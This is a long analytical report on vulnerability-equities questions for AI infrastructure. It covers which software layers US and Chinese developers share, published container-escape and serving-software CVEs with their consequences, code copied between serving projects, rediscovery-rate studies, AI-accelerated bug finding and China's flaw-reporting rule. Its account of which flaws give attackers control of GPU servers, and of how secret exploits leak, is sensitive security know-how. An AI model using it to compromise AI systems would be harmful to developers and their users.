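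*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail the part of DeepSeek's infrastructure where its models practise writing code and using tools during training. One unit of the system has about 160 servers and can run more than 380,000 separate practice environments at once. DeepSeek wrote the scheduler itself, but much of the rest is open-source software that American companies also use, including Linux, a lightly modified version of Docker, Amazon's Firecracker and the QEMU virtual machine software. For some tasks, the system also divides NVIDIA GPUs among several programs.

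The account describes a flaw in the Linux kernel, the layer that nearly everyone shares. One of DeepSeek's AI agents was searching through files, not trying to attack anything, when it read an obscure system file and triggered a kernel bug that crashed the machine. Huang and colleagues do not say whether the bug was already known or had any use beyond causing a crash, but an American laboratory training similar agents on the same kernel could have run into it too.

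The table brings this evidence together. The last column is a judgement, because developers rarely publish a complete list of what they run.

| Layer | American and allied users | Chinese users | Degree of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator, firmware and driver | NVIDIA at most developers; also TPUs at Google and Anthropic, and Trainium at Anthropic | NVIDIA for most leading models with a known trace; Ascend and other Chinese chips, mainly for inference | High in training, lower and falling in inference |
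| Chip programming platform | CUDA; Google's and Amazon's own software on their chips | CUDA on NVIDIA; CANN on Ascend | Follows the choice of chip |
| Container tools | Docker; NVIDIA Container Toolkit at major cloud companies | Modified Docker at DeepSeek; NVIDIA's toolkit probably common where its chips run in containers | High on NVIDIA systems |
| Machine learning framework | PyTorch at most developers; JAX at Google | PyTorch on both NVIDIA and Ascend; some MindSpore | High in PyTorch's common code, low in the code for each chip |
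| Serving software | vLLM and SGLang at many companies, including xAI for SGLang; private systems | vLLM's Ascend version; SGLang at Tsinghua University; DeepSeek's own system | Partial |
| Orchestration software | Kubernetes, Slurm and Ray; Meta's own scheduler | Customised Kubernetes at ByteDance; Ray at ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba; DeepSeek's own scheduler | Partial, with little current evidence |
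| Operating system | Linux | Linux | Very high, though versions differ |

### The same name on different systems

Two developers that both use Linux or vLLM may still not share a particular flaw, because programmers introduce flaws in one version and remove them in another. On the test cluster that Huang and colleagues describe, the servers ran Linux 7.0 while the virtual machines inside them ran Linux 6.1. A kernel flaw introduced after version 6.1 would affect the servers but not the virtual machines.

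Private changes make it harder to tell how much of the stack developers share. Yu found that vLLM's Ascend version is a separate, fast-changing body of code that replaces substantial parts of the original. When he used it to run two large models on 16 Ascend chips, he had to apply twelve patches of his own before both ran correctly, and turn off several features meant to make them faster. His system was then a private version of a vLLM variant. An exploit for ordinary vLLM might fail on it because the vulnerable function had changed or no longer existed. A private copy may also keep an old flaw after the main project has fixed it.

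An agency that compared only product names would sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate how much code rival developers share. It might keep a vLLM flaw secret to use against a rival whose own version did not contain it, leaving domestic developers at risk without any benefit. It might also conclude that a rival's private system was immune when the rival's engineers had copied the vulnerable file into it years before. To find out, the agency would have to examine the code the rival runs, which may require already having access to the rival's systems.

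When rival developers have the same flaw, network isolation affects what an intruder can do with it. DeepSeek's practice environments run untrusted code written by its models, so the company keeps these environments on a separate network from its GPU training servers, with one controlled channel between the two. It also runs its containers inside virtual machines, so a program that breaks out of a container must still escape the virtual machine. If a cloud company ran different customers' containers directly on the same server, without virtual machines, the same escape could immediately expose other customers' models.

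A flaw may thus be much more dangerous to one side than to the other, depending on how well each isolates its systems. A rival with careful internal barriers would lose little from a container escape, while a domestic start-up renting shared GPUs could lose everything on the machine. An agency deciding whether to keep such a flaw secret would need to compare the two arrangements, and it could infer almost nothing about them from the fact that both sides use the same product.

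### Published flaws in AI components

Researchers have reported serious flaws in several of these shared layers. These flaws are evidence of what such flaws can do and who would be exposed if a government kept a similar one secret. There is no public evidence that a government was keeping any of them secret before researchers reported them.

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives packaged programs access to a GPU, has had two severe container escapes. The cloud security company Wiz found both, and its report *NVIDIAScape* covers the second, CVE-2025-23266, in detail. Wiz showed the flaw to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin, and NVIDIA published its bulletin 59 days later. NVIDIA's advisory listed data tampering and information disclosure among the possible results (The Hacker News, 2025), so spying, theft and sabotage could all begin with such a flaw.

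NVIDIA's 2024 fix for the earlier escape, CVE-2024-0132, was incomplete, and the company released another in early 2025 under a new number, CVE-2025-23359. Operators who had promptly installed the first update were still partly exposed, and a government would not discover this by checking whether domestic developers had patched.

Wiz also found a chain of three flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which NVIDIA fixed in August 2025. This program for serving models is unrelated to the Triton language, which engineers use to write code for GPUs. The messaging flaws in the table come from a 2025 report by Oligo Security, which had also reported the attacks on Ray. In March 2026 Orca, another security company, reported two similar critical flaws in SGLang.

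| Flaw | Finder | Affected users | Access an attacker needs | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132, NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Wiz | Operators who run GPU containers with older versions of the toolkit | The ability to get a malicious container to run on the machine | Full control of the machine |
| CVE-2025-23266, NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Wiz | Users of versions up to 1.17.7, and of NVIDIA's GPU Operator up to 25.3.1 | The same; the machine need not be on the public internet | Full control of the machine, including other customers' data and models |
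| CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334, Triton Inference Server | Wiz | Users of versions before 25.07 | A network connection to the server, with no password | Control of the server, stolen models or altered answers |
| CVE-2024-50050, CVE-2025-30165, CVE-2025-23254 and CVE-2025-60455, messaging in four serving products | Oligo Security | Users of Meta's Llama Stack, vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server | A network connection to the internal messaging channel | The attacker's programs run on the server |
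| CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060, SGLang | Orca | Operators who use the affected modules and leave them reachable | A network connection to the module, with no password | The attacker's programs run on the server |

Most of the year's other examples are flaws in the GPU driver, including the large batch that NVIDIA disclosed in September. An attacker needs prior access to use a local driver flaw such as CVE-2026-24187, but any of the network flaws in the table could provide that access. An agency or a foreign service might therefore value a driver flaw more once it had found a flaw in the serving software.

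Like the GPU driver flaw, the toolkit escapes are most dangerous at cloud companies that let customers run their own containers. At a laboratory that runs only its own containers, an attacker would first have to deceive an engineer or tamper with the laboratory's container image storage. According to Wiz, all the major cloud providers build their GPU services on the NVIDIA toolkit, so even a careful laboratory could be exposed through the company that rents it machines.

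Chinese developers' exposure is harder to establish. Systems that run Docker containers on NVIDIA chips normally need the toolkit, and DeepSeek has at least one such system. But no public inventory shows which versions Chinese developers were using in 2025, or how quickly they updated. Their machines with Huawei's Ascend chips would not have been affected, because Huawei supplies separate container software for those chips.

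### Copied code

Products with different names can share a weakness. In 2024 researchers at Oligo noticed that Meta's Llama Stack accepted messages over a network without checking who had sent them, and decoded them with pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads. Meta fixed this in October 2024. The researchers then looked at other serving programs and found nearly the same mistake in vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server.

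The maintainers had borrowed from each other. The vulnerable file in SGLang opened with a note that it was "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server used ideas from both. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ, after ZeroMQ, the messaging library that all these programs used. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ channels open to the public internet. Not all of them would have had the flaw, but some clearly belonged to working AI services.

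Each project needed its own repair. In May 2025, vLLM switched its default to a newer engine that didn't have the flaw. NVIDIA added a check on where messages came from, and Modular changed the message format in June. At the time of Oligo's report, which The Hacker News covered in November 2025, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research program Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable. Four months later, Orca found flaws in other parts of SGLang that involved the same combination of ZeroMQ and pickle.

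In the roughly seven months between Meta's fix and vLLM's, anyone who understood what Meta had changed could have searched other projects for the same mistake, as Oligo's researchers did. If a government had found the Llama Stack flaw and told only Meta, the fix would have protected Meta's users while giving attackers a clue to the same flaw in other projects. To disclose such a flaw well, an agency would first have to search for copies of it, then tell all the maintainers at about the same time.

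Copying also makes it harder for an agency to judge whether keeping a flaw secret would leave companies at home exposed. A flaw in a serving program that only Chinese developers use may also be present in American companies' systems if the Chinese engineers adapted the relevant file from vLLM. SGLang's list of adopters, as Oligo quotes it, includes xAI, Amazon, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure as well as Tsinghua University in Beijing. The agency could search open-source projects for similar code fairly easily, but it could not search the private versions inside laboratories.

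### Export controls and the back door dispute

American export controls have reduced the overlap mainly by making NVIDIA's best chips harder to buy. Chinese companies that cannot get enough of them turn to Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Their engineers then write software for those chips, which makes it easier to switch to them again. Shan and Patel describe the relationship between Huawei and DeepSeek as a trade, because Huawei needs a leading AI laboratory to prove its chips and DeepSeek needs more computing power than it can buy.

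Beijing has its own reasons for encouraging the change, including suspicion of American hardware. In April 2025 the Commerce Department stopped NVIDIA from selling the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. The Trump administration reversed that decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to keep China "addicted" to American technology, according to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*. Members of Congress had meanwhile proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking in AI chips subject to export restrictions.

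On 31 July, about two weeks after the reversal, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and hand over supporting documents. A back door is a hidden way into a product, put there deliberately. The regulator was worried that someone could track the chips or switch them off remotely, CTV News reported. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone control them remotely.

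The regulator presented no technical evidence of a back door. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. A proposal to add tracking to future chips does not show that the H20 had it. The Chinese government also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, so its accusation is weak evidence about NVIDIA's products, though it is better evidence about Beijing's policy.

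That policy has outlasted the dispute. By the time President Trump agreed to let NVIDIA sell its more powerful H200 in China, Beijing was encouraging companies to use domestic chips, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*. Accelerators other than GPUs, most of them from Chinese makers, outsold GPUs in China in the first half of 2026, with 1.016 million units sold (IDC figures, cited in Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026)). Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reported that some analysts expect domestic chips to supply 90 per cent of the Chinese market eventually.

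Unlike a back door, a flaw that a government keeps secret was not put there on purpose, but a Chinese customer might not care about the difference. If the public learned that an American agency had kept a flaw in NVIDIA's driver secret for years, the Chinese regulator would have much better grounds for suspicion than it had in 2025. More Chinese developers might then leave NVIDIA. The company would lose sales because of a decision it had no part in, and later flaws in the driver would be less useful to the agency.

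The controls have not completely separated the stacks, and they may preserve some of the overlap. If DePue's analysis is correct, four Chinese developers have gained access to Blackwell chips despite the restrictions, though he does not claim to know how they did so or whether anyone broke the law. As long as a restricted chip is better for training, developers have a reason to seek it out, in other countries if necessary, and to keep using the software that comes with it.

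### Flaws that expose only one side

A flaw in Ascend firmware or in CANN would expose mainly Chinese developers. So would one in the parts of vLLM's Ascend version that Huawei's engineers wrote from scratch. These are the flaws that an American agency could most likely keep secret without endangering domestic laboratories. The agency would still have to check whether Ascend has customers in allied countries and whether American companies use products that contain the same code.

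In September, DeepSeek published some of its support for Huawei's Ascend chips in separate projects and some in the same projects that hold its code for NVIDIA's chips. Its engineers write many of its kernels in TileLang, a programming language that now supports both companies' chips. A flaw in a Huawei driver would affect only Huawei's hardware, but a flaw in TileLang's common compiler code could affect programs on either chip.

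Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are the opposite case. A flaw in their firmware would threaten Google, Anthropic and the customers who rent those chips, but would be of little use against a Chinese developer that has none. An American agency would therefore have almost no operational reason to keep it secret. A Chinese agency that found the same flaw could keep it secret at very little risk to Chinese developers, just as an American agency could keep an Ascend flaw secret at very little risk to American ones.

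NVIDIA's flaws are likely to move gradually towards this second group. If Shan and Patel's forecast is right, the GPU driver flaw will be less useful against DeepSeek in 2028 than it is now, while American developers that still depend on NVIDIA will be just as exposed. The board would miss this change if it checked each year only whether the flaw still worked. It would also need to ask how much of the rival's important work still ran on NVIDIA's chips.

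The agency may also have alternatives that expose fewer people at home. Yu's Ascend system crashed repeatedly under heavy use, sometimes with errors about out-of-range memory addresses, and he attributed many of his difficulties to immature software. He was studying reliability and did not test whether an attacker could exploit any of these faults. But immature software with frequent memory errors is a promising place to look for security flaws, and a team that found one might need the flaw in NVIDIA's driver less, at least for attacking systems that run on Ascend.

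## How likely others are to find the same flaw

A secret flaw in a product that both sides use harms developers at home only if someone hostile learns of it. A spy could steal the secret, an insider could leak it, or another team could find the flaw themselves. In 2017 two groups of researchers measured the rediscovery rate, which is how often another team independently finds the same flaw. Their figures differ widely, and both predate AI models that could do much of the searching.

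### RAND's study of a private stockpile

RAND had rare access to the records of a private group of exploit developers, which it called BUSBY. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. By March 2016, other people had found and publicised the flaws behind 75 of them, and BUSBY had disclosed another 8. A further 79 were still secret, including 13 in products no longer maintained. Programmers had removed 21 by rewriting the code, without anyone publicly identifying a security flaw in it. The status of the other 24 was uncertain.

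RAND used 127 exploits with known discovery dates to estimate how long a flaw stays secret. Many were still secret when the study ended, so RAND used survival analysis, which medical researchers use for trials that end while some patients are still alive. Averaging only the completed lifetimes would have given too low a figure. Assuming a constant risk of discovery, RAND estimated an average life of 6.9 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months, and a quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

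RAND's best-known figure is a rediscovery rate of about 5.7 per cent a year. RAND calculated it for a hypothetical organisation that checks its stockpile once a year and discards every flaw that has become public. In the median year, 5.76 per cent of the flaws had become public. With a check every 90 days, the median was 0.87 per cent. Over the full 14 years, about 40 per cent of the flaws became public.

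RAND's yearly discovery rate of 5.7 per cent is hard to reconcile with its estimated average life of 6.9 years. If the risk is constant, that average life implies a chance of discovery in any one year of 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13.5 per cent. Part of the gap probably arises because the yearly calculation included flaws that had disappeared in a rewrite or had an uncertain status, which makes the share of rediscovered ones smaller. The calculation also used the median, which gives little weight to the few years with many discoveries. An official who quoted only the 5.7 per cent would be using less than half the risk that the average life implies.

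RAND also found no statistically significant predictor of how long a flaw would last. Flaws in open and closed source code lasted about equally long, which is some reason to doubt that publishing the source of NVIDIA's kernel modules makes their flaws much easier to find, at least for human searchers. Local exploits, the kind in the GPU driver case, lasted 7.6 years on average and remote ones 5.1, but with so few exploits the difference could be chance. BUSBY had bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, and seven of those became public, on average after less than a year and a half.

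Some people in the exploit trade thought an average of 6.9 years was far too long. Logan Brown of Exodus, a company that sells exploits, put the average closer to one year and the maximum at three, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

### Duplicate reports to vendors

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead searched the bug records of four open-source products for flaws that two or more separate parties had reported. The first version of their paper, in July 2017, drew on more than 4,000 flaws and put the rate of such duplicates at roughly 15 to 20 per cent a year. They then found that some of the Chrome duplicates were automatic reports from Google's own testing system or repeat reports from one person, so they rechecked the records and published lower figures in October.

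| Product | Years | Flaws in the sample | Flaws with a duplicate report | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The revised sample consists of serious flaws from a population of 4,209. The rate to use is 12.7 per cent, because the figures "over 4,000 flaws" and "15 to 20 per cent" come from a version that Herr and colleagues later corrected. In July they had also suggested that rediscovery of the NSA's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped that calculation from the revision because no public research showed what the government's flaws were like.

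OpenSSL's low rediscovery rate may reflect poor record-keeping. Its most famous flaw, Heartbleed, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so the count leaves out even this clear case of rediscovery.

More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. This is partly an effect of the method, because people have little reason to report a flaw after the vendor publishes a fix, so later rediscoveries are rarely counted. If a government kept the same flaw secret, there would be no fix, and other people could go on finding it for years.

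### Why the two rates differ

Herr and colleagues gave several reasons why their results differed from RAND's. BUSBY's exploits came from a team that chose flaws for use in operations, and such flaws may be harder to find than the ones people report to vendors. About 60 per cent of BUSBY's exploits affected closed-source products, mainly Microsoft's, whereas all four products in *Taking Stock* are open source. RAND also counted a flaw as rediscovered only when it became public, while Herr and colleagues counted any second report to the vendor.

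Rediscovery rates also vary with severity. Bugcrowd, a company that pays outsiders to find flaws for its clients, told Herr and colleagues that it received duplicates for 16.9 per cent of its most serious flaws and for more than a quarter of those in the next two grades. An agency's best flaws might therefore have a lower rediscovery rate than a broad sample of reported flaws.

Neither study could count cases in which a hostile intelligence service found a flaw and kept it secret, which are the cases that matter most to domestic AI developers. Most of the people counted in these figures reported the flaw, and the vendor fixed it. If an agency were using a GPU driver flaw and an independent researcher reported it to NVIDIA, the agency would lose its access, but domestic laboratories would be safer. The published rates are therefore better for predicting how long an agency can use a flaw than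 how often an enemy will find it.

The only public sample of flaws held by a government is tiny. Herr and colleagues noted that others had already found one of five serious flaws among the NSA tools that leaked in 2017. That is a rate of 20 per cent, but nobody outside the government knows what share of the NSA's stock those five represented.

A rediscovered flaw can become dangerous quickly. RAND found that BUSBY's developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. If a foreign team worked as fast and found the GPU driver flaw just after the review board's annual meeting on it, the team could have an exploit ready about eleven months before the board reviewed the flaw again.

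### The risk across twenty flaws

The more flaws an agency keeps, the more likely it is that someone else will find at least one. If each of *n* flaws has the same yearly chance *p* of rediscovery, and rediscoveries are independent, the chance that someone finds at least one within a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 20 flaws at RAND's figure of 5.7 per cent, the chance is 1 − 0.943^20, or 69 per cent.

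| Yearly rate for one flaw | Where the rate comes from | Chance of losing at least one of 20 in a year | Average number lost | Chance of losing a particular flaw within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND's yearly figure | 69% | 1.1 | 11% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, revised | 93% | 2.5 | 24% |
| 15% | Herr and colleagues, low end of the first version | 96% | 3.0 | 28% |

The last column is relevant to Aitel and Tait's estimate that an agency needs about two years to make full use of a flaw. At the revised rate, the agency would have roughly a one in four chance of losing the GPU driver flaw before those two years were up.

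The assumption of independence is often wrong, because several flaws may be in the same piece of code. Suppose the 20 flaws form four groups of five, and anyone who finds one flaw in a group goes on to find the rest. If each group has a 5.7 per cent chance of being found in a year, the chance of losing at least one flaw that year falls from 69 to 21 per cent. The average number lost is unchanged, because five flaws are now lost each time.

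A better search tool raises the risk for every flaw at once. Suppose each flaw has a 3 per cent chance of rediscovery in an ordinary year and a 30 per cent chance in one year out of ten, when a much better tool appears. The long-run average is still 5.7 per cent, and the chance of losing at least one flaw in a randomly chosen year is about 51 per cent. In a year when the better tool appears, however, the agency would lose six flaws on average. If its records covered only ordinary years, it would have no warning of such losses.

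### What AI has done to the rates

The data from 2002 to 2017 may describe ordinary years. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation were among the first partners, so the companies and volunteers who maintain much of the AI stack had an early chance to search it for flaws. Microsoft's MDASH and OpenAI's Daybreak, two more AI tools for finding flaws, followed in May, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026).

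The number of known flaws then rose steeply. Microsoft fixed 206 in its June update, a record at the time, and 622 in July. By September the monthly figure was above 900. The number of flaws catalogued worldwide in a year has passed 100,000. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published at the end of September, concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation and the types of flaw found. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google's analysts found AI-discovered flaws more likely than others to let an attacker run programs on a machine remotely. In the AI stack, flaws in serving software fit that description better than a local flaw in a GPU driver does.

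Duplicate reports are more direct evidence of increasing rediscovery than a growing number of discoveries is, because every team could be finding different flaws. Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel's security list, said in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that the list had gone from two or three reports a week two years earlier to five to ten a day by early 2026. Most of the recent reports were correct, and duplicates came in every day, "something that never happened before".

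Other maintainers described the same thing in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a discussion on an open-source security mailing list. Clemens Lang of Red Hat said that separate groups using AI were reporting the same flaws before maintainers had published a fix. Greg KH (2026), a senior kernel developer, said the kernel was getting such duplicates within a few days of the first report. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, came closest to giving a rate. He thought "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs had been reported more than once.

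His estimate is well above the 12.7 per cent in *Taking Stock*, though both measure roughly the same thing, duplicate reports before a fix. But his is one developer's impression of one project. It also covers flaws of every severity, and judging by Bugcrowd's figures, minor flaws seem to attract more duplicates. Another participant in the discussion had reported about a dozen flaws to a major project without hearing of any duplicates.

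In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, called its private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were running the same AI tools on the same code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux security list unmanageable*. New kernel documentation requires people to report AI-found bugs in public, because if one person's AI tool has found a flaw, other people's probably will too. By the same reasoning, an agency that found a Linux flaw with a widely available model would have almost no basis for making a NOBUS claim to the review board.

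So far, attacks have not increased as sharply as discoveries of flaws. CyberScoop reported that the security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws credited to AI in the first half of 2026 and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same share as for all flaws. But most of the big search programmes had been running for only a few weeks of that period, and VulnCheck could count only attacks that somebody noticed. Attackers are also targeting AI software itself, which accounted for almost 6 per cent of the 495 flaws VulnCheck listed as exploited.

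Google said in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it may have prevented a large-scale attack by finding a zero-day exploit that it believed the attacker had developed with AI.

### Tests of whether AI models find the same flaws

In 2026, several teams tested whether AI models find the same flaws when they search the same code. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) had each of several models scan the same JavaScript code five times. Of the flaws that Snyk's own scanner had already found, the models found 158 at least once and 134 in all five scans. About half of their additional findings appeared in only one of the five scans. Some of these additional findings will have been false alarms, so the inconsistency does not prove that real, unknown flaws are hard to find twice.

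*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) avoided that problem by counting only confirmed flaws. It ran each model twice and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of flaws found in both runs by the number found in either. If each run found ten flaws and seven were the same, the two runs together found 13 different flaws, and the index would be 7/13, or 0.54. The actual scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.83 depending on the model. Two intelligence services using the same model on the same code would therefore get overlapping lists, but each could easily miss something the other had found.

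A service that repeats the search will miss fewer flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested models on 95 publicly catalogued flaws that the security company AISLE had found with its own AI systems. The models received the files containing the flaws and had to identify the exact error. Even without the most advanced models, the researchers found most of the flaws again, though no single run came close to finding them all. Repeating scans with one model helped, but dividing the same number of scans among several models helped more, because each model missed different flaws.

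*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) got a different result with harder flaws. It used six flaws that public patches link to Anthropic's work with Mythos, and again told each model which file to examine. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the Chinese model Kimi K2 found none. The test dates from May, and developers have released much stronger models since. The test also didn't show how much of Mythos's success came from the model and how much from the search system and budget that Anthropic gave it.

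Before asking to keep a flaw in a GPU driver secret, an agency could run a similar test by having several publicly available models search the driver a few hundred times. If any of them found the flaw, the agency should assume that a foreign service could too. A negative result would be less useful, because it would hold only until someone released a better model. In the *HoF-Bench* and Mythos tests, the models were told which file to examine, and a foreign service would not have that help. This makes a failure to find the flaw more reassuring and a success slightly less alarming.

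How long a negative result stays valid depends on how fast other models catch up. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If only the most advanced closed model could find a flaw in January, anyone with enough computing power might be able to find it by August. Some less advanced models are already useful. Forescout, a security company, tested 50 commercial, open-source and criminal models and found that all of them could complete basic vulnerability research, whereas 55 per cent had failed a year earlier. Half could also write working exploits without help, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* (2026).

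The best closed models have since moved further ahead. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models had their safeguards off and did original security research during the runs. The institute was testing whether they could break into a network, so the result is only weak evidence about whether they would find the same flaw as an intelligence agency. But it suggests that a government with full access to such a model could search for flaws at a cost that most agencies would find negligible.

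### Whether flaws will run short

If AI finds flaws faster than programmers create them, the supply might eventually run low. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, makes this argument about the hacking tools that governments use to get around encryption. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) summarises his argument that technology companies could use AI to search their own products continuously and fix flaws before anyone turns them into weapons. Government agencies would then compete with vendors for a shrinking number of usable flaws.

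Hamid Kashfi, a security researcher, estimates that about 20 flaws go unreported for each one reported. If he is right, a vendor that fixes 1,000 reported flaws leaves about 20,000 others in place, and the record totals of 2026 have barely reduced the supply. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* illustrates that fixing one flaw noticeably improves a product that has six, but not one that has 6,000.

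The disagreement is older than AI tools. RAND recalled that in 2014 Bruce Schneier thought flaws were plentiful, while the security expert Dan Geer thought they were scarce enough for the American government to buy every one on the market.

Researchers can estimate how many flaws a system has from how many of the same flaws two independent searches find. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose teams A and B search a driver independently and find 90 flaws each, 30 of them the same. Team B found a third of team A's flaws, so it probably found about a third of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 270. If only five had been the same, the estimate would be 1,620.

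On this reasoning, the many duplicates in the Linux kernel support Green, because they suggest that searchers are drawing on a limited supply of flaws. But the method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. When some are much easier than others, teams keep finding the same easy ones, and the estimate comes out too low. The kernel could have a few easy flaws that everyone reports and a very large number of hard ones that nobody has found. That would be consistent with Kashfi's estimate and with the poor results of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the Mythos flaws.

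Both views give an agency a reason to keep the GPU driver flaw and a reason to disclose it. If Green is right, the flaw is hard to replace, but NVIDIA or someone else will probably find it soon. If Kashfi is right, disclosing the flaw would not help domestic developers much, but the agency would not lose much either.

Future releases may help decide between them. NVIDIA disclosed 98 flaws in its display driver at once in September 2026. If the batches shrink over the next few years while people search just as hard, Green's prediction will look right for that driver. If they stay the same size, either the supply of flaws is larger than he expects or NVIDIA is adding new flaws as fast as it removes old ones.

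### China's reporting rule

The chance that an intelligence service learns of a flaw also depends on who must report flaws to the government. China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, in force since 1 September 2021, require companies that supply hardware or software in China to report any flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. The rules also restrict publication before a fix is ready and forbid sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. They encourage independent researchers to report flaws to the ministry but do not require it.

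An early case showed how broadly the ministry interpreted its claim to such information. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging program used around the world, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the program. The ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

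Less is known about what the ministry does with the reports. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced how the ministry shares them with China's national computer emergency team, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* linked the rule to Chinese state hackers' increased use of zero-days and suggested that the rule might help the government stockpile flaws. This is good evidence that Chinese intelligence can see the reports, but only circumstantial evidence that hackers have used them, since an increase in zero-day attacks could have other causes.

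China's rule that companies must report unfixed flaws to the government can make the state much more likely to learn of a flaw than any single Chinese team is to find it. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance per year of finding a particular flaw, and each would report it. The chance that the state learns of it within a year is then 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10 per cent, even if its own hackers never look. The American government has no equivalent power to make companies report flaws before they are fixed.

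For the AI stack, the rule's effect depends on whose product contains the flaw. Huawei would have to report a flaw in its Ascend driver. DeepSeek might have to report one in the kernels it publishes, if the rule covers code that a company gives away. vLLM and SGLang use some of those kernels, so such a report could let Chinese intelligence know of a flaw in American companies' serving software before those companies did.

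The rule also complicates disclosure. NVIDIA supplies products in China, so if an American agency told the company about the GPU driver flaw, that might start the 48-hour period for reporting it to the Chinese ministry. It is unclear how NVIDIA applies the rule. If it does report such flaws, Chinese intelligence could learn of this one weeks before the fix was ready, and disclosure would have given the rival a flaw it might never have found by itself.

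## How kept flaws have been leaked, stolen or captured in use

An agency can also lose the secret of a flaw that nobody else has found independently. A thief can copy the exploit from the agency's files, an employee can sell it, or a target can record it in use and rebuild it. The best-documented cases involve Windows computers and iPhones, so applying them to AI components is an extrapolation.

| Secret | How it escaped | How long its owner had it | First sign that others had it | Vendor's fix | Known victims |
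|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue, a Windows exploit | Theft or leak from the NSA | More than five years | January 2017 | March 2017 | Over 300,000 computers in one attack alone |
| Another Windows flaw, CVE-2017-0143 | Probably captured in use | Not public | March 2016 | March 2017 | Organisations in Hong Kong and Belgium, then elsewhere |
| EpMe, a Windows exploit | Captured in use or stolen | Since 2013 or earlier | October 2014 | March 2017 | Possibly an American organisation |
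| Eight exploit components from the contractor Trenchant | Sale by an insider | Not public | October 2024, after sales that began in 2022 | Not public | None named |
| Coruna, an iPhone toolkit | Unknown, possibly the same insider | Not public | February 2025 | January 2024, for the first exploit seen | iPhone users in Ukraine and many other countries |

### The leak of EternalBlue

EternalBlue exploits a flaw in Windows network file sharing that lets an attacker run programs on another machine without a password. The NSA used it for more than five years. During that time, some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough that they should reveal it, according to a Washington Post account relayed in Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*.

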